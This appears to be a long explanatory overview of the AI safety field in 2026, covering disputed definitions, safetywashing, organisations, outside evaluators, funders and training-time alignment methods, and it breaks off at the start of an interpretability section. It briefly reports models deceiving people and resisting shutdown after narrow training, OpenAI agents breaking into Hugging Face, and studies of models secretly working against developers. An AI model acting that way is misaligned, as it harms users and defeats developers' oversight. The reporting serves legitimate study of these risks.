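# The AI safety field: who works on what, and how to judge whether a project is useful, genuine or co-opted

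## What counts as AI safety work, and why it is disputed

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Twenty years ago, the field consisted of a handful of charities and academics who worried about machines cleverer than people. Today it includes people at the companies that build the largest models, and at universities, government institutes, charities and start-ups. One person writes proofs about idealised agents, another tests whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen, and a third drafts legislation. No authority decides who belongs to the field, and its members disagree, sometimes sharply, about which of this work makes anyone safer.

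### Safety work and capabilities work

People in the field usually contrast safety work with capabilities work, which lets an AI system do more, or do the same thing more cheaply. For example, training a larger model on more data is capabilities work, while finding out whether that model deceives its users is safety work. Plenty of research fits both descriptions. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique used to train modern chatbots.

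After its first round of training, a language model simply continues text. It may answer a question with more questions, because its training data contains many lists of questions. Developers therefore ask people to rate the model's answers, thumbs up or thumbs down, and then train it towards the answers people liked. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes the model better at following instructions. That is a safety gain in a plain sense, since the model does more of what its user meant. Researchers use the word "alignment" for getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and the same training that improves alignment also makes the model far easier to sell.

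*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) explains why safety and capability are so hard to separate. People prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to please people partly means training it to be more intelligent. More capable systems also have fewer random accidents, but can do more damage when used maliciously. In ordinary computing, by contrast, a program's speed is easy to distinguish from its security. The paper also sets out a harsher argument that today's alignment is really "business alignment", because companies train models on preferences about tasks such as summarizing, code completion and copy-editing, and a model that satisfies them has mostly become better at office work. Ren and colleagues don't trust verbal arguments of this kind in either direction, and propose measuring how closely scores on safety tests track general capability.

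The overlap extends to work with no obvious customer. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, which should help people catch a dangerous model but might also help them build a stronger one. Larsen and Lifland (2022) raised this concern about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. They thought its interpretability team was well aware of the trade-off, but Larsen, who wrote most of the piece, still wished the team would publish less.

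### The central problem

RLHF depends on a person being able to tell whether an answer is any good. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay about the methods that companies were using on models such as ChatGPT, argues that this will stop working because "humans won't be able to reliably supervise superhuman models." If a system writes a million lines of code that no engineer can follow, a rater may approve it because it looks fine, and training will then reward code for looking fine.

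That would matter less if people could always fix the damage and try again, which is how engineers normally learn. But an AI system that has acquired money, computers and the means to resist a shutdown may leave nobody able to try again. Together, these two difficulties form the central problem, which is how to ensure that AI systems more capable than people keep doing what people intend, when nobody could undo a serious failure.

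*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lays out the usual argument for expecting trouble from advanced AI. As AI systems become more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions with less human supervision. Their training won't have captured exactly what people wanted, either because the reward measured the wrong thing or because the system learned a goal that matched the right one during training but differs from it in other situations. Since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to accumulate them. The paper quotes Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, as saying that humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'".

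A person can reject a step in that argument and still work on AI safety, because AI could cause other harms. The dispute over what counts as AI safety starts with those harms.

### Broader and narrower definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe two rival ideas of the field. On the Safety Conception, a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Those harms include biased hiring software, lost privacy and misinformation as well as human extinction. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. They find that many researchers would agree with the broad definition if asked, but speak and act as though the narrow one were true.

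They want the field to adopt the broad definition in earnest because a discipline's boundary affects who gets grants, who collaborates with whom, and which experts politicians listen to. But even the broad definition excludes research that isn't mainly about reducing harm, such as work on whether an automated decision is legitimate, or on justice for people whom a system has already harmed.

Official bodies have lately moved the other way. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's Technology Secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), on the UK Parliament's website, lists the risks he had in mind: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A UK government press release added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new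 name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had earlier committed to tackling a range of harms through the institute and now risked leaving nobody to address them. The two accounts differ on whether the announcement mostly changed the institute's name or withdrew a commitment.

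The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that came out of a 2023 summit of governments, also narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped these and kept to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, partly to avoid duplicating a United Nations panel. Its scope is still much wider than the central problem. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption to labour markets, and one of its eight chapters on particular risks covers loss of control.

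Much of the work these bodies leave out belongs to AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies fairness, accountability and the present effects of automated decisions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main complaint against each field. Critics of safety research say worry about speculative catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics of ethics research say calls for justice or inclusion often give engineers nothing specific to change in a model.

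Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the distance between the two fields. They took 6,442 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025, labelled each as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, and mapped who had written with whom. In 83.1% of collaborations, the two authors were in the same group. But about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists, so the separation is less complete than that figure suggests. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) class 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged from the tensions between the fields. However, a paper gets their lowest mark for engagement if it never mentions the other field, which is normal in specialist writing. These numbers show that the two groups rarely work together, but not that either is deliberately ignoring the other.

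Anyone surveying the field has to choose a definition of AI safety before counting anything. A university fairness researcher, for example, is an AI safety researcher under some definitions but not others.

### Useful, genuine, co-opted

Under the Safety Conception, whether a project counts as safety work depends on what it aims at. Someone deciding whether to fund a project or take a job on it needs to know more than its aim. People tend to confuse three separate questions.

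A project is *useful* if its success would reduce risk. It is *genuine* if its actual aim matches its stated one. It is *co-opted* if it has come to serve the interests of a sponsor or company instead of its stated purpose, whether or not anyone intended that.

A doctoral student might spend three years proving that a certain kind of idealised agent will always let its owner switch it off. Her work is genuine and isn't co-opted, since she is sincere and nobody is paying her to reach a particular answer. But it is probably useless, because the proof assumes an agent with a short, explicit list of goals, and no system that anyone is building has such a list.

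A start-up might sell banks a tool that catches AI agents when they exceed their permissions. Its founder might want to get rich and never have thought about superintelligence. If the tool works as advertised and prevents some harm, the work is useful. It is also genuine, because the company doesn't overstate what it does. The profit motive doesn't make it co-opted, because selling the tool was the purpose from the start.

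Co-option can be much harder to see. A charity that tests whether models would help someone make a biological weapon might, over several years, come to depend on one AI company for most of its income. Its staff might then stop proposing the kind of test that annoyed the company last time, even though nobody told them to. The remaining tests may still catch a dangerous model, so the charity can be co-opted and useful at once.

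A company might also publish, as safety work, a method for getting a model to finish longer jobs without supervision. Fewer botched jobs may well mean fewer accidents, but the paper still isn't aimed at safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe something similar as "superficial co-optation", where people invoke another community's concerns as cover and change nothing about their own methods. Although they call it co-optation, it is a failure to be genuine in the sense used here.

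Usefulness is the hardest of these to judge because it requires a forecast. The student's proof might matter if someone later builds the kind of system she assumed. Usefulness also depends on what other people do with the work. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay by an AI researcher, warns colleagues against looking for a technical field so reliably good that they can stop thinking about corporate ethics and geopolitics. The essay argues that no field is like that, including technical AI safety, because it matters where ideas land and who applies them. For example, a method that makes a model obey its user perfectly will work just as well for a fraudster.

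### How the surveys began

While the field was tiny, anyone interested could keep track of it by talking to people. Larsen and Lifland's table of groups lists only three clearly founded before 2015: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (2005), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in California (which they date to about 2005), and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The field grew quickly after that. For 2015, *Timeline of AI safety* lists the founding of OpenAI, an open letter on artificial intelligence and a conference in Puerto Rico. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, made AI safety a focus area, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI launched at Berkeley. The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year, gave machine-learning researchers five problems they could start on, including how to supervise a system whose work is hard to check.

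Donors now had to choose between charities with little information. In 2016 a pseudonymous writer, Larks, published *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison*, and repeated the review every year until 2021. Larks assessed charities roughly as a securities analyst assesses companies, reading what each had produced and comparing it with its budget. One early reader pointed out that the review would also help anyone who wanted an overview of the research. In *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, Larks also asked of each paper whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway, a question that recurs in later arguments about capabilities work. An obvious weakness of the method was that it favoured published articles over blog posts, conferences and outreach. By the last review, Larks had so many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, that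 Larks told readers to assume one for every organisation.

In 2022, Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours compiling an overview of who was doing what in technical alignment, and why. They wrote that no good source existed despite a clear need. The overview covered 24 groups and projects, ranging from DeepMind, where they estimated that 20 to 25 of more than 1,000 staff were on alignment teams, to one person's summer project. They said they knew little about academic work, expected some errors, and hoped readers would correct them. A later survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, argued that nobody can improve how the field uses its people and money without first knowing where they go now.

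By then people had begun to suspect that some of the growth was fake. On 1 July 2022 Scholl (2022) proposed calling this "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. He modelled the word on greenwashing, which he illustrated with Chevron, a company that keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and has spent many millions advertising it. He argued that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped it. He pointed to a new company that planned to train models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl probably didn't coin the word, since a commenter remembered hearing it often among AI ethics people in 2018, but his post popularised it. A year later it had reached the scholarly literature,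 where *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies it to, among other things, companies that misrepresent capabilities developments as safety improvements.

The meaning of "safetywashing" has since drifted. Scholl was mainly complaining about misleading claims, which is a charge that a project isn't genuine. In 2024, Ren and colleagues applied the word to techniques that people mistake for safety research although they improve safety no more than they improve everything else. A sincere researcher can make that mistake. The word is also harder to apply fairly than "greenwashing", because an outsider can measure an oil company's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how much safer a piece of research has made the world. This makes it easy for people to use the word against any approach they dislike.

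### Where people in the field part ways

People who agree on the central problem still disagree about who is working on it. Nguyen and Barnett (June 2026) wrote in *PSA* that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligent systems. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center (a theory group), probably one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They said most of the rest did indirect work such as capability tests, risk assessments and policy. They weren't calling this a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment either. One respondent estimated that perhaps a few hundred people did direct alignment work, and called it a "definitional stretch" to exclude those who make gradual improvements to current models. Another asked why work on a speculative theory of how to interpret models should count when work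 on making today's models more honest did not. The two sides were largely looking at the same researchers, but they disagreed about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to much stronger ones.

Disputes like this one involve four views of what makes safety work worthwhile. Some people hold that only work on the hardest part of the problem counts, because methods that succeed on weak systems may fail on the powerful ones that matter. Others think useful work needs the most capable models, and therefore the companies that build them. A third group counts work as safety progress only if it improves safety by more than the general rise in capability would have anyway. A fourth holds that whoever funds and employs safety researchers ultimately decides what their work is for.

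## Who works on AI safety at the end of 2026

The people who hold these views, and the people they argue about, work in about ten kinds of organisation. Knowing who funds an organisation and how much of a frontier model its staff can see helps a good deal in judging its work. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of the day, and a handful of companies own nearly all of them. Some employees of these companies can read a model's training data and watch the model while it learns. Most other researchers use the same paid service as any customer, or download a weaker model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

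| Type | Examples | Who pays | Access to frontier models | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | The company | The fullest, including unreleased models | Safeguards, risk reports, research papers |
| Outside evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | Donors, in METR's case | Whatever each company agrees to | Risk assessments, test results |
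| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, EU AI Office | Taxpayers | Voluntary agreements in the UK and US, legal powers in the EU | Tests, standards, guidance |
| Non-profit research groups | Redwood Research, FAR.AI, Center for AI Safety | Mostly donors | Mostly public and downloadable models | Papers, methods, software |
| University groups | Center for Human-Compatible AI, MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group | Universities, public grants, donors | Mostly public and downloadable models | Papers, trained students |
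| For-profit safety firms | Goodfire, Gray Swan AI, Faculty | Investors and customers | Depends on the contract | Tools, paid testing |
| Governance institutes | GovAI, CSET | Mostly donors | Rarely more than the public has | Reports, advice to officials |
| Advocacy groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI, PauseAI | Mostly donors | None beyond the public's | Campaigns, lobbying |
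| Training programmes | MATS, Astra, GovAI's fellowships | Mostly donors | Depends on the mentor | New researchers, first papers |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Wealthy individuals | None needed | Grants |

### Inside the frontier companies

MATS Research, a charity that trains newcomers to the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that these companies separate safety research from implementation. A researcher might look for a new way to detect lies in a model's output. An implementer then has to add the method to a product without making the model worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS Research, nobody can study implementation from outside, and companies tend to fill these jobs with engineers they already employ. So some of the people who decide how safely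 a product behaves came from ordinary engineering and probably wouldn't appear on a list of AI safety researchers.

Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that at the end of the month OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that the team still exists, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Neither side disputes that different senior people are now responsible for different risks.

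Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three more of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says a manager told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He believes he was dismissed for warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports the company's position that there had been a "significant breach of trust" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers wrote that former colleagues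 were now afraid to speak and no longer knew what was allowed. An outsider can't tell which account is right.

David Robinson, who worked on the documents in which OpenAI describes each model's risks, also left the company during the year. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* does not establish why. Anyone relying on a list of OpenAI's safety leaders should check its date.

People also move freely between types of organisation, as the careers of the three dismissed researchers show. Korbak came from Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which now inspects OpenAI from outside.

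Anthropic employs interpretability researchers and teams that assess the risks of its models. Its "responsible scaling officer", co-founder Sam McCandlish, oversees the company's safety policy. Google DeepMind has technical safety and governance staff. Meta set up a small alignment and safety group within its superintelligence effort in 2025.

Other developers do far less. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) concludes that Elon Musk's xAI and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, "basically don't have safety teams". The notes come from a contractor who spent several weeks that spring trying to list every safety organisation for MATS. They rely almost entirely on public information, so they could miss a team that publishes nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded start-up, is even harder to assess because it published little more than a short manifesto in its first two years.

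### Evaluators from outside

A company that assesses its own models has a reason to find them safe. Outside evaluators are supposed to help counter this bias, but they can only assess what the company lets them see. Until 2026, that was often a model that was about to be released. This began to change in autumn 2026, partly because companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September that committed them to using outside auditors or evaluators.

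Among outside evaluators, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has had the most access to an AI company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about its systems. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

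Anthropic gives other evaluators less information. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also created a middle level of access, which gives an evaluator more information and lets it publish without approval, subject to redactions. It has an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, for model testing, but that work is at an early stage.

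In an earlier project at Anthropic, METR spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI itself was much of the reason. But METR opens its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by saying that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help competitors. METR was allowed to describe what was missing and how much its conclusions depended on it, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

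OpenAI started its own scheme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish.

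Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of the promise. Apollo, one of the assessors, has six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. That restriction matters because assessors may not be able to tell from a test result alone what the company knew or why it went ahead.

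METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so money is unlikely to be its main constraint. Security may become the main constraint as evaluators gain more access. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

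### Government institutes

Unlike a non-profit evaluator, a government can change the law if a company denies it access. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, as the government shifted its focus towards standards, security and competitiveness. Both have relied on voluntary agreements with companies to test models before release.

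The EU AI Office, set up in 2024, is a regulator as well as a centre of expertise. Under the EU's AI Act, it can ask a company for documents about a general-purpose model, and for access to the model if the documents aren't enough. The office also oversaw a code of practice that describes how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, including a vice-chair from GovAI, a research institute in London.

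Taxpayers fund all three bodies, so they don't depend on donors or AI companies. But public funding ties them to the priorities of whoever is in office, as the British institute's change of name showed.

### Researchers without a company's keys

Many non-profit research groups were founded by people who wanted to work on the central problem outside the companies building the systems. Redwood Research in Berkeley is best known for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. FAR.AI studies weaknesses in AI systems and runs events for the field. The Alignment Research Center works on theory, and Timaeus on the mathematics of how models learn. The Center for AI Safety publishes research and campaigns for legislation, so it belongs in two rows of the table.

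These groups rely mostly on donations. They can run experiments on a model that anyone can download, including training it to misbehave and then trying to detect the misbehavior. They usually can't do the same with a company's best model unless the company cooperates. A small model may be enough for developing a method, but finding out whether a particular frontier model hides its reasoning requires access to that model.

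University groups have similar access, and less computing power than a company. They are usually built around one professor, such as Jacob Steinhardt at Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT or David Bau at Northeastern University. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is larger. University groups draw on a mix of university salaries, government research grants and safety donors. Besides publishing papers, they train students, who can take skills such as studying deception in language models to a company or a government institute. Academics also do much relevant work without calling it AI safety, and most safety papers now come from authors with no visible tie to a dedicated safety organisation or funder.

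For-profit firms sell safety to the companies that use AI as well as to the companies that build it. Gray Swan AI, Virtue AI and Lakera help protect AI products from attackers, for example by testing whether a cleverly worded message will make a customer-service bot reveal private data. Customers are more willing to pay for protection from a loss they can imagine having next month than from a catastrophe nobody has yet seen. A firm that wants to work on the central problem may therefore need patient investors, a contract with a frontier company, or a product that helps with both kinds of risk.

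### Governance and advocacy

Governance institutes study what companies and governments should do about AI, and try to get their findings to people who can use them. GovAI, founded about ten years ago, is one of the larger ones. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 40 full-time staff at the end of that year and spending of $11.9 million, almost double the year before. In one project, researchers asked experts and professional forecasters how soon language models would reach certain dangerous biological abilities. The models had already passed thresholds that the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. GovAI also advises frontier companies on their safety frameworks, the policies that define when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection. That work can influence a company directly, but outsiders can't easily see its effect.

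Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does comparable research in Washington, with more attention to national security and competition with China. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London advises the British government on extreme risks. Some governance work is closer to engineering, such as FlexHEG, an effort to design chips whose use could be verified without revealing private data. If it succeeded, governments could check whether companies follow a rule about computing power without trusting the companies' own accounts.

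Advocacy groups start from a conclusion and try to win support for it, but their goals differ. PauseAI wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI campaigns against superintelligence and lobbies politicians to restrict it. Americans for Responsible Innovation works within ordinary Washington politics. The MATS contractor had never heard of that group before finding that it had 34 employees, a former congressman as its founder, and probably more than $20 million a year. The contractor also credited it with defeating an AI proposal by Senator Ted Cruz, though it is rarely possible to tell whether one group's lobbying decided a legislative outcome.

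AI safety has become a broad category. The Human Line Project collects accounts of people whose mental health deteriorated while using chatbots. The Windfall Trust works on how to share the economic gains from AI. The Buddhism & AI Initiative, which has four members and seed funding, aims to bring contemplative ideas into AI development. Of these, the Human Line Project clearly counts as AI safety on the broad definition.

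### Training programmes and what they produce

The field grew faster than universities could supply people for it, so charities set up their own programmes to bring people in. The best-known, MATS, pairs each newcomer with an experienced researcher for a project lasting about three months. Astra, another fellowship, also places people with mentors. BlueDot runs courses, Kairos supports student groups, and Impact Academy helps people in mid-career move over from other professions. Fellowships in technical research will probably produce between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, a large number for a field of this size. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

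GovAI has the most detailed figures on the governance side. Its three-month fellowships drew about 18,000 applications in 2025 for 74 or 81 places (the annual report gives both numbers), so fewer than one applicant in 200 got in. GovAI says about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Others are studying, in temporary posts or in other fields, including technical AI safety. MATS says 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation. These figures don't show how many would have entered the field without the programmes. Programmes this selective admit people who already had good prospects and may already have been set on working in the field.

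Even so, a fellowship gives an employer something a degree doesn't, a mentor who has had three months to judge the candidate's work. When MATS Research asked organisations why they turned away promising juniors, the main reason was that they had too few senior people to supervise them. Employers therefore look for someone who can work alone from the first week, and the evidence they trust most is the opinion of a colleague who has worked with the candidate. Some employers told MATS Research that three months was still too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision.

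MATS runs one of the main programmes and chose whom to interview, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether the field needs programmes like its own, though its findings don't especially favour them. If the field is short of senior people, taking in more juniors may mostly produce more rejected applicants. The interviewees also expected AI to take over much of juniors' routine work within two to five years, which would worsen the shortage of judgement. Most fellowships train researchers, but safety organisations also struggle to find people who can run an office, manage a project or lead a team. GovAI planned to test a fellowship for such applicants in the summer of 2026.

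### The funders

A small number of donors pay for much of the AI safety work done outside companies and governments. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, probably provides well over half of all charitable money for AI safety. Its main backers are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and also makes its own grants.

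The same funders appear throughout the field's accounts. GovAI and MATS, for example, both thank Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. A project that all three dislike can still find other donors, but it will have a harder time raising money than an equally good project that they favour. Coefficient Giving also avoids some kinds of project altogether because of its public position.

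Somewhere between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, and some of them say they leave good projects unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. More money may make this problem worse. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would let employees and early investors sell their holdings and donate some of the proceeds.

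### China

China's safety organisations don't fit neatly into the types above, because universities, state laboratories and independent institutes are less clearly separated there. English-language directories tend to miss groups that publish mainly in Chinese.

Of the AI safety groups in Beijing, Concordia AI, founded in 2020, is probably the easiest for a foreign reader to follow. It calls itself a social enterprise, reports in English on safety research and policy in China, advises Chinese developers and helps arrange meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2024, works on both technical and policy questions. Other groups include a laboratory for AI safety and "superalignment", the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, and Yaodong Yang's alignment group at Peking University.

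The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network through which existing Chinese institutions speak to foreigners about the risks of advanced AI and advise their own government. Unlike Britain's national institute, it has no staff of its own and almost no budget. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* quotes the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as saying that the arrangement spares the government from having to "pick winners" among rival institutes. Carnegie also found the association's claim to official support credible. The MATS contractor thought the network was better coordination than the West had managed. That may be true, but the association's ability to represent its members abroad doesn't necessarily mean it can test a model or make a developer change one.

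Several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models. This gives outside researchers in China, as well as those in London or California, the advantage of being able to examine the models without asking permission. However, a downloaded model doesn't show what the developer saw during training, and the developer doesn't have to act on anything outsiders find.

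### Closures and changes of purpose

Several organisations that shaped the early field have closed or now do something else. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money. GovAI had begun there before becoming independent. New York University's Alignment Research Group, which Sam Bowman founded in 2022, also ended in 2024. By then, Bowman had joined Anthropic.

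MIRI is still open. For many years it worked on the mathematics of how a very capable agent should reason, but in 2024 it turned mainly to advocacy and policy because its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. They now want governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. Old surveys list MIRI as a theory group, so someone relying on one might offer it the kind of project it has given up. Ought, a research charity, also changed when it moved most of its staff and its main product into a company, Elicit, in 2023.

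Many smaller projects stop. *Map of AI Safety v2*, an online directory made by volunteers that sorts the field into 16 categories, includes a "graveyard" for discontinued work. The MATS contractor also found many websites with a problem statement, an appeal for help and a contact address, but no sign of any work since. The contractor later heard that one of these projects might have been working quietly all along.

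## What the research programmes try to do

Most technical work in these organisations belongs to a research agenda, a line of research with a stated problem, a method and a way that success would make AI safer. Organisations share agendas, and a large company pursues several at once. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the fullest catalogue. It is the third edition of a yearly survey and covers work up to November 2025. It estimates the staff on many agendas in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time worker or the same amount of work split among part-time workers. The estimates are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Adding them up would also count some people twice, because a researcher may work on several agendas.

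*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a newer list that came out of a conference in Singapore in May 2026. It sets out priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries discussed, and the unsolved difficulties of each priority.

### Shaping behaviour in training

The largest agenda grew out of RLHF, which trains models on people's ratings. Developers train a model, look for things it does badly, adjust the data or the training method, and train again. Arb Research calls this iterative alignment and estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on it "in some sense", counting the teams at most AI companies that refine a model after its first round of training.

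Iterative alignment aims to stop a model from ignoring or misreading what people want. Arb Research lists several assumptions that must hold for it to keep working with stronger models. One is that abilities improve smoothly, so that developers see problems coming. Another is that a model can't deceive its trainers at the first attempt. The approach also assumes that training a model towards good behaviour steers it away from bad behaviour that developers never thought to test.

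Experiments on "emergent misalignment" show that the effects of training can spread unpredictably. Researchers trained models further on one narrow antisocial task, and some of the models began to deceive people, give harmful advice and resist shutdown, none of which the training had rewarded. Some researchers find this encouraging, since good behaviour might spread in the same way. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model during training to misbehave mildly, in the way they expect it to pick up anyway. Because the model is then following an instruction, the training does less to make it behave badly in general. Developers remove the instruction when they release the model.

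In a written constitution, a company describes in ordinary language how its model should behave. A model compares sample answers with that description, and training rewards the answers that fit best. In deliberative alignment, a variant from OpenAI, the model learns to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before it answers. Outsiders can notice when a model departs from a written standard, which is harder when the standard is only implied by thousands of thumbs-up ratings. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better at following such documents as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its graphs illustrate the author's intuitions and aren't based on measurements.

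No document can foresee every case. Casper and Mindermann point out that some laboratory protocols are used in both harmless and dangerous biology, and that a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Critics also worry that a more capable model might reason about its own goals and find that they had always differed slightly from those in the document.

Data filtering happens before training, whereas the previous methods all work on a model already trained on a large part of the internet. Developers run a classifier over the training data, discard whatever it flags as dangerous, and train the model on the rest. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2025 with text about biological hazards. According to Casper and Mindermann, filtering was more than ten times as effective at making the model resist learning the dangerous material later as safeguards added after the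 first round of training. This resistance matters most for models with published weights, because anyone can retrain them.

Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work full-time on data filtering, a small number given the method's result. Part of the reason may be cost, since testing a filter properly means training a model from scratch. Researchers also don't know which abilities filtering can remove. Even a perfect filter limits only what a model knows, so it offers little protection against a model that uses harmless knowledge to pursue the wrong goal.

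### Looking inside models

A deceptive model might pass every test of its behaviour. Interpretability researchers hope to catch it by examining its weights and internal activity, which are billions of unlabelled numbers.

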